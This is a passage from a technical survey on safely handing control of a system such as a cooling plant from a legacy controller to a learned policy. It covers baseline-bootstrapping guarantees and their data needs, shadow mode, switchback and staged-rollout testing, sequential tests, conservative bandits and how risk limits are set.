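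A variant lets the algorithm reduce the probability of a rare action but never raise it. If the first action looks worst and the fourth looks best, the probabilities become 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, but in their experiments it was usually both safer and better.

If the legacy controller always takes the same action in a given state, SPIBB changes nothing. Every alternative action has a count of zero, so the algorithm copies its legacy probability, which is also zero. Most cooling plants are in this position because their controllers are rule-based.

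When the logs contain variation, SPIBB has an advantage over importance sampling, which can need exponentially more data as the number of steps grows. SPIBB reuses each recorded step separately, and the bound on its shortfall grows only in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). But it depends on a correct list of states. If two situations that behave differently share one state, SPIBB adds their counts together and its estimates are wrong however large N is.

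### How much data the guarantee needs

The threshold N decides how cautious SPIBB is. Laroche and colleagues begin with an earlier result for the case in which every pair reaches the threshold and the algorithm simply optimises the estimated model. For that policy to be at most ζ worse with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that:

N ≥ 8V² ÷ (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2·S·A·2^S ÷ δ )

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible size of the return. For a tiny problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the factor multiplying the logarithm is 8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.0025), or 320,000, and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair. An early version of the paper lacks the factor of 2 inside the logarithm, but correcting this raises N only slightly, from 8.0 million.

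SPIBB's own theorem, which allows some pairs to fall short, is more demanding:

ζ = 4V ÷ (1 − γ) × √( (2 ÷ N) × ln( 2·S·A·2^S ÷ δ ) ) − gain predicted by the estimated model

(The published theorem has the logarithm outside the square root, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, restate it with the logarithm inside, which agrees with the earlier result.) Leaving aside the predicted gain, limiting the shortfall to 0.1 now requires about 33 million visits per pair. Changing the action in all 100 pairs would take 3.3 billion records, which a plant that makes ten decisions a day would need about 900,000 years to collect.

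In practice researchers set N far lower. Scholl and colleagues found that 7 or 10 visits gave the best results on their two test problems. If N is 10 in the small example above, the theorem permits a shortfall of 181, less the predicted gain. Returns in that example lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can be more than 2 worse than another, and the guarantee, though still true, rules out no possible shortfall.

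SPIBB still has a sensible rule and a good experimental record. Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 repetitions per environment, each time generating a new dataset, training on it and measuring the result. SPIBB beat its competitors on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Scholl and colleagues' tests, with 10,000 trials per algorithm, algorithms that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions had the best averages, while those that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, mostly had the best results in the worst 1% of runs. The worst runs matter more for a handover because an operator has one dataset and cannot average over thousands.

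This record is weaker evidence for a real plant than it may seem, because Scholl and colleagues chose N by trying several values and measuring the true performance of the resulting policies. An operator does not know the true performance, so setting N to 7 because it worked on a simulated river assumes that the plant resembles the river.

### A softer rule and a failed proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N at 10, the algorithm ignores what it has learned from nine visits and fully trusts what it has learned from ten. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Each pair has an error e that shrinks with the square root of its number of visits, and in every state the new policy must satisfy:

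sum over actions of e(s, a) × | π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) | ≤ ε

Suppose two actions have errors of 0.1 and 0.4 and the budget ε is 0.1. Moving a probability p from one to the other uses 0.1p + 0.4p of the budget, so the algorithm can move at most 0.2. Well-tested actions have smaller errors, so the algorithm can change their probabilities more than those of poorly tested actions. This method, called Soft-SPIBB, did better than SPIBB in experiments and has a claimed proof of safety.

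Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof fails. It assumes that the average error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current error. If a state has a single action that leads to one of four other states with equal probability, then after 100 visits to it each of the four has had about 25, so the error there is about twice as large. With n successor states, the error grows by a factor of at least √n, so two successors are enough to break the assumption if γ is above about 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also found no randomly generated test problem with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held for every state-action pair.

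The corrected version, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, adds the condition that in every state the new policy's actions must have an average estimated return at least as high as the legacy controller's, assuming the legacy controller takes over again afterwards. The shortfall is then at most ε × G ÷ (1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G is the largest possible return. The proof also requires the recorded returns for each state-action pair to be independent of one another. A plant produces one continuous log, and returns from overlapping stretches of it are not independent.

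Scholl and colleagues used Wet Chicken, a simulation of a boat on a river of 25 squares, to test whether the corrected guarantee is useful. The boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but starts again if it goes over. The legacy policy steers for the middle of the river, makes a random move 20% of the time and scores 29.5. The best possible score is 43.1. The researchers allowed the new policy to score up to 8 less than the legacy policy, which guarantees a score of 21.5, barely more than the 20.7 a boat scores by moving entirely at random.

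Improvement was slow even with so weak a guarantee. The worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6 after 5,000 recorded steps, almost the same as the legacy policy. After a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error formula that accounts for how much the returns vary. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that it is looser than it needs to be. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this test because it would have needed about 2 million visits per pair. The correct number for a δ of 5% is about 2.07 million, and the 1,832,114 they print corresponds to a δ of 95%.

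Another algorithm in the test, DUIPI, came much closer to a useful bound. It estimates the variance of each action's value and lowers the uncertain estimates. With 500,000 steps, its worst runs averaged 37.7, and its lower bound was 37.2. But DUIPI assumes that the values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them, so its bound is only as reliable as those assumptions. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it returned the legacy policy without the random moves.

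### Needing less data

The simplest improvement is to prove a tighter bound. The 2^S in SPIBB's formula makes N grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds in which N grows only with the logarithm of that number. For the 25-state example, these bounds require about 18 million visits per pair, or 13 million in their tightest form, instead of 33 million. The reduction is modest here but becomes very large in problems with many more states.

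**Shared structure.** Parts of a system often have the same unknown probabilities. For instance, two pumps of the same model might be equally likely to fail. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) lets the user declare which state-action pairs share their probabilities, then adds up the visits to all of them. Before using any data, it also discards every action whose best-case return is lower than the return guaranteed from the same state in the worst case, since no optimal policy would use that action.

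Tests of these ideas used five small environments, with 1,024 random datasets per setting. Pooling visits reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in a grid world and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Discarding hopeless actions reduced it by a similar factor in two environments and had no effect in the other three. Using an automated logic solver to discard actions more thoroughly was impractical. One solver took six hours to establish that it could not discard a single pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

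Even with these savings, the guarantee is not informative. With N at 200 and δ at 5%, the permitted loss was about 41 points in rock-paper-scissors and about 2,895 in a taxi simulation. Raising N to 1,000 reduced the rock-paper-scissors loss to 19. Because the permitted loss shrinks roughly with the square root of N, reducing that loss to 1 point would take around 350,000 visits. Pooling also adds a risk, because one wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three environments, some runs ended up worse than the legacy policy, and the drops were larger with pooling than without.

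*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) limits the number of decisions that the new policy changes. Its algorithm, Decision Points RL, considers an action in a state only if the logs contain that action there at least N times and its average return there is at least as high as the legacy policy's. A state with such an action is a decision point. In all other states the algorithm outputs "defer" and the legacy policy acts. Because the legacy policy itself acts in those states, the algorithm doesn't need to know its probabilities, which is useful when the legacy policy is a group of doctors.

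Its guarantee depends on the number of well-visited pairs, not on the size of the whole problem. For the 25-state example, with returns between 0 and 1, it requires about 300,000 visits per pair, around a hundredth of SPIBB's requirement but still far more than most plants could record. The table compares the three bounds for a shortfall of 0.1 and adds a problem with 100,000 states, about as many as five plant readings with ten levels each would produce.

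| Bound | Visits per pair, 25 states | Visits per pair, 100,000 states | N in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 33 million | 89 billion | 7 or 10 |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, simpler form | 18 million | 40 million | 200 or 1,000, by Engelen and colleagues |
| Decision Points RL | 300,000 | Up to 640,000 | 50, on hospital data |

On the hospital data, which came from intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the algorithm deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated value exceeded the doctors'. That estimate came from off-policy evaluation, with all the weaknesses that the AI Clinician exposed, so it doesn't show that patients would do better. Frequent deferral also keeps the list of proposed changes short enough for a doctor or plant engineer to read through and object to particular ones. They could hardly do this with a policy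 that changes everything slightly.

**Ruling out dangerous actions.** SPIBB protects the average return but assumes the legacy controller is safe. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which forbids any action whose chance of leading to an unsafe state before a target is reached is above a threshold. The shield restricts both the learned policy and the legacy policy. To calculate the chance for each action, they use the logs to compute an interval for the probability of each possible transition, then assume the least favourable probabilities in those intervals and the safest possible choices after that action.

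In 1,000 runs on each of four benchmarks, with N set to 3 or 7, shielding helped most when data were scarce. On the largest benchmark, a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The difference mostly disappeared with large datasets.

This is closer to what a risk gate requires, but it needs more prior knowledge. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, so the shield can't protect against a failure nobody thought of. The thresholds were also loose, at 20% in three benchmarks and 1% in Pac-Man. With Galesloot and colleagues' interval formula, estimating the probability of a single transition to within 1 in 10,000, with a 5% chance of error, would take about 184 million visits. They note that other statistical methods may give tighter intervals.

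The learned policy's total risk can exceed the threshold, because the calculation assumes the safest choices after each action and the policy may make other permitted choices. The guaranteed improvement is over the shielded legacy policy, which may earn less than the controller actually running the plant.

### Beyond small, discrete problems

Real plants have continuous readings and settings, and an exact temperature almost never recurs, so plain counting fails. Laroche and colleagues built SPIBB-DQN, a neural-network version of SPIBB that uses pseudo-counts. These estimate how often the logs contain situations similar to the present one. SPIBB-DQN learned reliably from fixed data on a simulated navigation task. However, their theorem about this form of the algorithm covers only finite problems, and with a neural network the protection depends on how accurate the pseudo-counts are.

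Sharma and colleagues handle continuous states by counting recorded states within a chosen distance. On Atari video games, their algorithm learned good policies from 100,000 samples of a player who made the worst move half the time. Their guarantee also holds for continuous states, with an added penalty for treating neighbouring states as alike, but to calculate that penalty an operator would have to know how quickly an action's value changes between neighbours. The continuous version also evaluates a change to only one decision at a time, assuming that the legacy policy acts from then on. It could miss a change that helps only in combination with later ones, such as chilling a storage tank overnight.

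Most large-scale work on learning from fixed data offers no such guarantees. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, from September 2026, describes the two common strategies of penalising the policy for straying from recorded actions and lowering the estimated value of actions the data do not support. Both follow the same idea as SPIBB, but neither by itself gives the operator a ζ and a δ. Sharma and colleagues identify opposite weaknesses in the two strategies. Staying close to recorded actions preserves the faults of a legacy policy that is both erratic and poor. Lowering estimated values to account for uncertainty can rule out a well-tested action merely because it leads to many different states, each rare in the logs.

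A cooling plant's legacy controller is a program that anyone can inspect, so its policy is easier to establish than a hospital's. Where the legacy policy is unknown, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed estimating it from the logs for use in SPIBB. Sharma and colleagues found that using an estimate made SPIBB's worst results noticeably worse in their grid world. But even when operators know the legacy program, they don't know how the plant would respond to settings it has never used. If the legacy controller has never run the water two degrees warmer, these methods will not select that setting, and only a trial on the live plant can show whether it saves money.

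## How is control widened once the policy meets the live system?

Before letting the candidate policy act on the real system, operators usually run it in shadow mode while the legacy controller stays in control.

### What shadow mode can test

Shadow mode mainly tests software. Engineers learn whether the candidate responds in time, handles a missing sensor and produces settings the equipment can accept. In the tests of embodied agents in *Governed Capability Evolution*, isolated testing found 60% of the detected faults and shadow running found the other 40%.

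Engineers can also use the records to find where the candidate disagrees with the legacy controller, and investigate the largest differences before anything depends on them. A low rate of disagreement isn't a reason to favor the candidate, because it can improve on the legacy controller only where the two disagree.

Shadow mode cannot show how the disagreements would have turned out. Suppose that at ten in the morning the candidate would run the example plant's water two degrees warmer. The legacy controller keeps the water cold, so nobody learns how the chillers would have responded. At eleven the candidate makes its next choice for a building that the legacy controller has kept cool. Under the candidate's control, the building might be warmer by then, and a small misjudgment at ten might lead to a larger one at eleven. Extending the shadow period from a month to a year does not help, because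 the plant still never enters the states that only the candidate would produce.

A legacy policy that varies its actions at random is a partial exception. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) proposes "gated deployment", in which the candidate waits in a staging area while the current policy collects data. Analysts reweight those data by importance sampling, and the candidate takes over once they can reject the hypothesis that the current policy is better. The method is for contextual bandits, problems in which each decision stands alone, such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor. In a cooling plant, one action affects the next state, so the weights would multiply over the day as before.

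### Four ways to grant partial control

Operators with many users or sites can give the candidate a random share of them and compare the two groups over the same days, so that weather and demand affect both alike. The comparison is misleading when one group affects the other, which statisticians call interference. For example, two bidding programs may draw on the same advertisers' budgets. The one that spends faster leaves less for the other, so it looks better than it would if it ran the whole market. Something similar could happen in the example plant if the candidate ran one of two chillers. The other chiller would make up any shortfall in output, and the candidate would seem to save energy.

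The share of the system that the new policy controls also has to resemble the rest. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), a paper from the ride-hailing company Uber, warns that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still do harm when the company releases it in every city.

A second option, called a switchback, is to alternate control of the whole system between the two controllers from one period to the next. Trials in commercial buildings have often alternated by day. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) notes that switchbacks remove interference between groups, because only one treatment is active at a time, but allow carry-over, in which one period affects the next. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of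 carry-over to the statistician William Cochran in 1939. Cochran and colleagues later alternated the diets of dairy cows to measure the effect on milk.

In a cooling plant, carry-over can easily make the candidate look better than it is. Suppose the example plant has a storage tank, and the candidate ends each of its days with 3 units' worth less cooling in the tank than the legacy controller would leave. The candidate's day looks 3 units cheaper, and the legacy controller's next day costs 3 units more because it has to refill the tank. If the two controllers alternate days, the measured difference is 6 units too large, so a true saving of 8 would look like 14. Under permanent control, the candidate would start each day with the tank already low, and the extra 6 would disappear.

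The usual remedy is to discard the data from a "burn-in" after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that with one series of T periods, the error of a standard switchback cannot shrink faster than 1/∛T, so halving it takes at least eight times as many periods. With a suitable burn-in, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, so halving it takes a little over four times as many. This depends on the previous controller's effect fading within the burn-in. Longer periods leave more time for that but give fewer switches, a trade-off that *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes as a central design question. When there are several units, such as buildings, *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends running the design on each and combining the results for greater precision.

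Operators can also limit how far the candidate's settings may depart from the legacy controller's, rather than where or when it acts. The bias then comes from extrapolating the savings from small departures to larger ones. Suppose the plant's cost is lowest four degrees above the legacy setting and rises with the square of the distance from that point. If moving all four degrees saves 8 units, moving one degree saves 3.5, and an operator who multiplied by four would expect 14. Extrapolation can also underestimate the saving. If the saving comes from switching off a whole chiller, small departures may show no gain.

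The fourth way is to let the candidate act only in chosen states, such as mild weather. A simple comparison of the candidate's hours with the legacy controller's would mostly compare mild hours with hot ones. Operators therefore need to alternate or randomise between the two controllers within the chosen states, and they learn nothing about the candidate in other states. They also need to monitor the system after control returns to the legacy controller, which may start from an unusual state left by the candidate.

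### A learner that takes over state by state

Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, let the learner itself find the states in which it should act. They call this "reinforcement learning in shadow mode", which is misleading because their learner does take control. At each step the legacy controller and the learner propose an action each, and the system carries out one of the two. The learner trains on the result even when the action was the legacy controller's.

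They tried two ways of choosing between the proposals. One compares Q-values, the learner's estimates of the total future reward after each action, and carries out the learner's action only if that action has the higher estimate. The other gives the learner an extra output between 0 and 1, and the learner takes control when this output is above a threshold.

The test was a simple navigation task on a 10-by-10 square. The legacy controller heads straight for the goal, which is the best route unless an obstacle blocks it, and then the controller gets stuck. A learner without the legacy controller's help failed to learn the task. The two combined did better than the legacy controller alone, although they still used the legacy action in more than 90% of steps. The learner mostly took over behind the obstacle and handed control back once past it.

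The second method worked less reliably at first. When the learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it tended to leave everything to the legacy controller. Gassert and Althoff fixed this by rewarding progress towards the goal, or by penalising the learner for proposing actions far from the legacy controller's.

The evidence is thin for a real handover because it comes from five training runs on one task, in which a collision only leaves the agent where it was. More importantly, the Q-value rule compares two estimates without accounting for their uncertainty, so it can hand over control simply because the learner overestimates the value of its action. The estimates start out random, and Gassert and Althoff report that the rule used more of the learner's actions early in training. On a physical plant, the method would first need a confidence bound and limits on the learner's actions,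 although they conclude that it can readily be deployed on many systems.

### The gain gate for the example plant

Suppose the operators of the example plant choose alternating days and have dealt with carry-over. They pair each candidate day with a similar legacy day and want to know how many pairs the gain gate needs. For a one-sided test the standard formula is:

n = ( (z₁₋α + z₁₋β) × σ ÷ Δ )²

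Here α is the permitted chance of passing a candidate that saves nothing, 1 − β is the power, the chance of passing one that saves Δ, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a paired difference. The z-values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for 95% and 0.842 for 80%. With σ at 20 units and Δ at 8, the formula gives (2.487 × 2.5)², or 38.7. The operators therefore need 39 pairs, or 78 days of operation, half of them under the candidate.

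After the last pair they average the 39 differences and subtract 1.645 × 20/√39, or about 5.3 units, to get the lower confidence bound. The candidate passes if the bound is above zero, meaning that the average measured saving is more than 5.3 units. A power of 80% still leaves a one-in-five chance of a false hold for a candidate that really does save 8 units a day. (If the operators also have to estimate σ from the trial, they need one or two more pairs.)

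The number of pairs needed is very sensitive to the size of the saving. A candidate that saves 4 units needs 155 pairs. If the operators restrict the plant to one-degree departures and the saving falls to 3.5 units, the candidate needs 202 pairs, which takes more than a year of operation.

Reducing the noise is often the easiest improvement. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that adjusting for each device's pre-test behavior clearly shortened software tests at Netflix. If the plant's operators could explain half the remaining variance by adjusting for humidity and occupancy, they would need 20 pairs instead of 39.

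The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but a hot week or a dirty filter can affect several in a row. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, corrects for this by replacing the number of days with an effective number, which is the square of the number of days divided by the sum of all the correlations between them. If each of the plant's differences has a correlation of 0.3 with the next and none with later ones, 39 pairs count as about 25 independent pairs. An operator who ignored the correlation would pass a worthless candidate nearly 10% of the time instead of 5%.

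### Why stopping at the first good result breaks the test

Few operators will wait 78 days without looking at the data. If they test it every few weeks and promote the candidate as soon as it passes, a candidate with no real advantage gets several chances to pass by luck. When researchers repeat a two-sided 5% test on accumulating data, the chance of at least one false positive is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, according to a table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The chance is almost as high for the plant's one-sided test, at about 13% with five looks. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain eventually.

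Early stopping also exaggerates the gain, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If the plant's operators first check the results after 8 pairs, the standard error is about 7 units and the candidate needs a measured saving of at least 11.6 units to pass. Any trial that passes at that check will therefore overstate the true saving of 8 units by at least 45%.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) argues that nobody can enforce a ban on early looks and that statisticians should provide methods that allow for them. Operators also have good reasons to look early. If the candidate is wasting 20 units a day, they should find out before the 39th pair.

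### Tests that stay valid at every look

One solution is to plan the looks in advance and make each one stricter, so that the total chance of a false pass stays at the chosen level. This method, called a group sequential test, came from clinical trials. At each look, the trial ends in success if the result crosses an upper boundary, is abandoned if it crosses a lower one, and otherwise continues.

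Perini and colleagues base their boundaries on the probability that an experiment will pass its final test, given the results so far. They launch the new feature if that probability is high enough and abandon it if it is low enough. On about 2,000 of Meta's experiments, applying this rule daily from the fifth day cut the average duration by 43%, from 14 days to just under 8. An undecided experiment could run for 17 days, and the rule allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, twice that of the plant's gate.

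A confidence sequence is more flexible because nobody has to plan in advance when to check the data. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with 95% probability at one sample size fixed beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. Operators can therefore check it every morning and stop collecting data whenever they like.

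Karampatziakis and colleagues explain their version as a bet. To test whether the true value is v, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against v on each new observation. If v is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. A value of v is therefore implausible if the gambler's wealth reaches 20 by betting against it, and the remaining values form the interval.

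This freedom costs data. Zhao and colleagues use a formula that suits the example plant:

half-width = √( V(V + τ) ÷ τ × ( 2·ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ) ÷ V) ) )

V is the variance of the average difference, which is 400 divided by the number of pairs. The user chooses τ to match the size of effect worth detecting, and 64 is reasonable for a saving of about 8. With α at 5%, the interval's half-width after 39 pairs is 9.7 units, compared with a margin of 5.3 for the single test. The interval is wider partly because it guards against errors in both directions. If the measured average stays at 8 units, the interval's lower end passes zero after about 58 pairs. If the candidate instead costs 16 units a day more than the legacy controller, the operators will typically know this after about 16 pairs.

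These corrections made a large difference when *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (Zaidi, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) replayed 345 real experiments under different stopping rules. Uncorrected peeking led to 78 launch recommendations, but 50 of those experiments would have shown no significant effect if run to the end. A test valid at every look led to 32 recommendations, 17 of which ended up neutral or negative. The rule based on predicted success led to 26, 8 of which ended up neutral. The comparison somewhat favors the prediction rule, because that rule is designed to predict the same final result that the researchers used to score it.

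Even a valid test can fail if people don't follow its stopping rule. Perini and colleagues report that experimenters often keep a test running after the rule is met, hoping for confirmation. When the result favors launch, the delay mostly wastes time, but continuing after the threshold for abandoning a feature is met gives a bad feature extra chances to pass. They recommend that software carry out the decision, with exceptions only for data faults named in advance.

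### How rollout systems promote, hold and roll back

Internet companies have built these tests into the systems that release new software. A canary release goes to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the old version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the version at Netflix. The test compares whole distributions instead of averages, since a release can lengthen the longest delays before a film starts without changing the average delay. It took 65 seconds to detect a release that slowed start-ups and 11 seconds to detect another that prevented some films from playing. The older fixed-size tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

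A cooling plant cannot match that speed, because Netflix's test receives a stream of events from many devices and a plant produces one paired difference every two days. The rule for ending the test transfers better. Lindon and colleagues stop when they have shown either that there is a difference or that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose, so they don't treat a lack of evidence as evidence that the release is harmless.

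Other systems are less strict. Uber's example schedule goes from 1% of users to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over five days, continuing unless a sequential test detects a deterioration. If the test has little power, the rollout can continue even when the deterioration is real. One of the three scheduling methods in Uber's paper addresses this by requiring enough data to detect a deterioration of a chosen size.

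*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn tolerates false passes at the early stages. LinkedIn measures risk as the size of a feature's relative effect multiplied by the fraction of users it affects and the fraction of traffic at the next stage. Minimum values for both fractions prevent a very harmful feature from passing just because few people see it. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of promoting a feature whose risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of stopping one whose risk is acceptable. If there is no verdict after seven days, the system promotes the feature.

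They accept these error rates because LinkedIn has systems that identify bad experiments quickly. They also advise against lingering at the small stages, because small trials are slow to detect effects. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of traffic that gets the new version, so the variance at 5% is about 5.3 times as large as at 50%. A feature that loses 1% of revenue may go undetected during two weeks at 10% of traffic, while two days at 50% would reveal it. The longer trial also does more damage, because it exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days of full traffic rather than 1. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, their rule recommended promotion from the 5% stage after one day in 58% of cases, and a full week of data supported the recommendation every time. The rule roughly halved the time needed to reach the 50% stage.

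| System | Promotes when | Holds when | Stops or rolls back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, Lindon and colleagues | Any deterioration is smaller than the tolerance | Neither result is established | The new version is worse on some part of the distribution |
| Uber, Zhao and colleagues | No deterioration has appeared and the schedule allows it | The schedule requires more time or data | A monitored measure deteriorates significantly |
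| LinkedIn, Xu and colleagues | Risk is acceptable, or seven days pass without a verdict | There is no verdict yet | Risk is too high |
| Meta, Perini and colleagues | Final success is likely enough | The probability is between the two limits | Final success is too unlikely |

Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) report in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* that Adobe offers confidence sequences to its business customers, so companies without their own statisticians can now use them. Promoting a candidate by default when the result is undecided suits software that a company can switch off in seconds. In a plant with expensive compressors, an undecided result should keep the candidate at its current stage. None of these tests is designed to prove that a very rare harm is rare enough.

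### Exploring on a budget

A staged rollout fixes the candidate's exposure in advance. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, let exposure depend on how well the whole system has done so far. In a bandit problem a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, sees only the reward of the one it chose, and tries to earn as much as possible in total. One of the options here is the legacy policy. At every round t, the learner must satisfy this rule:

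total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

Here μ₀ is the legacy policy's average reward per round and α is the fraction the operator is willing to give up. The budget is the left side minus the right, and it must never become negative.

If α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the rule requires a reward of 0.45 per round. A legacy round yields 0.5, which adds 0.05 to the surplus. A trial of an unknown option might yield nothing, so the learner has to allow for a shortfall of 0.45, which takes the surplus from nine legacy rounds to cover.

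The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound for the reward of each option.
2. Select the option with the highest upper bound, which is the most promising one given what the learner knows. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.)
3. Calculate the budget as it would be after trying that option, using the lower bounds for it and for all the learner's past choices.
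4. If the budget is not negative, try the option. Otherwise use the legacy policy for this round.

Trials use less of the budget as the learner gathers evidence. Once an option's lower bound reaches 0.4, a trial reduces the budget by 0.05, which a single legacy round offsets. At 0.45 or more, trials no longer reduce the budget.

A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to run the legacy policy until the budget covers the most that an ordinary learning algorithm might lose, and then learn freely. They show that it loses much more than Conservative UCB. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an ordinary learner with K new options loses about √(Kn) over n rounds compared with always choosing the best option. BudgetFirst multiplies this loss by 1/(αμ₀), while Conservative UCB adds K/(αμ₀). With four new options, 10,000 rounds and the numbers above, the ordinary learner loses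 about 200, BudgetFirst about 4,000 and Conservative UCB about 280. After a million rounds, BudgetFirst loses about 40,000 and Conservative UCB about 2,080. Wu and colleagues also prove that some additive loss is unavoidable.

Later papers extend the idea to decisions that depend on the circumstances. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so trying one option also gives the learner information about others. In their analysis, the reward lost to caution does not grow with time. They add that even plentiful data from the legacy policy may give good estimates only for the kinds of action it has taken, which is the coverage problem again.

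In practice these algorithms can be more cautious than the rule requires. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found that a simulated learner that could check the budget exactly did almost as well as one with no constraint, so most of the loss came from pessimistic estimates of the budget. Their algorithm uses the rewards actually received to estimate the budget more tightly. It also considers every option the budget allows, instead of going straight back to the legacy policy when the most promising option would exceed it. Checking the constraint only at set dates, as a manager might, reduced the loss further.

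*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the method beyond linear models. It works with costs, so the total must stay below 1 + α times the legacy total. Its algorithms avoid confidence bounds, which are hard to construct reliably for a neural network. Instead, the learner predicts the cost of each action and chooses at random, giving lower probabilities to actions that look more expensive. With three actions, predicted costs of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60, and an exploration setting of 20, it would choose them about 64%, 25% and 11% of the time. Before acting, it checks the budget, allowing for the network's past prediction errors, and uses the legacy action if the check fails. The budget constraint still only adds a term of roughly K/α to the regret, where K is the number of actions. The algorithms did better than earlier conservative ones on real data.

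For the example plant with α = 0.1, total cost could never exceed 110% of what it would have been under the legacy controller. Each legacy day would add 10 units to the budget. A candidate day that might cost as much as 150 units would use up 40, so the operators could try the candidate on about one day in five at first. Deb and colleagues still treat each decision as separate, but a storage tank links one day to the next. They also assume the operators know the legacy controller's expected cost each day or can estimate it without bias.

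The rule also applies to totals, so a long uneventful period allows heavy losses later. In the earlier example, a learner that has run the legacy policy for 1,000 rounds has a budget of 50 and may make 111 worthless trials in a row. That might be acceptable for advertising revenue, but not for server cooling, where a thousand days of good cooling do not make up for one day of overheating.

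## How are risk thresholds set, and what does it take to show they are met?

Operators need a limit on how often a harm such as overheating may happen, however much the candidate policy saves. The example plant's limit is one event in 10,000 hours. Operators can base the limit on the legacy controller's record, the amount of harm people will tolerate, or the cost of further precautions.

### Where the limit comes from

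The easiest limit to defend is that the candidate must be no more dangerous than the legacy controller, or than the human operator it replaces, because the handover then adds no risk on average. But the benchmark can change over time. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, call human driving performance "a moving target". American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so matching it is a modest achievement. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks driverless taxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

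A policy that lowers average risk can also raise the risk for one group. Suppose a new driving policy cuts deaths among car occupants from 80 to 40 but raises deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 30. Total deaths fall by 30%, so the policy passes a test based on the total, even though pedestrian deaths rise by 50%. Phil Koopman (2025), in a mailing-list post on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that such risk transfer, and "hot-spots" where risk is concentrated, matter to public acceptance and are not captured by net failure rates.

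Operators can set a separate limit for each group, but then there is less data to check each one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) puts the overall crash rate of Waymo's driverless taxis 68% below that of human drivers, but only 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the higher rate there might be due to chance or a real problem.

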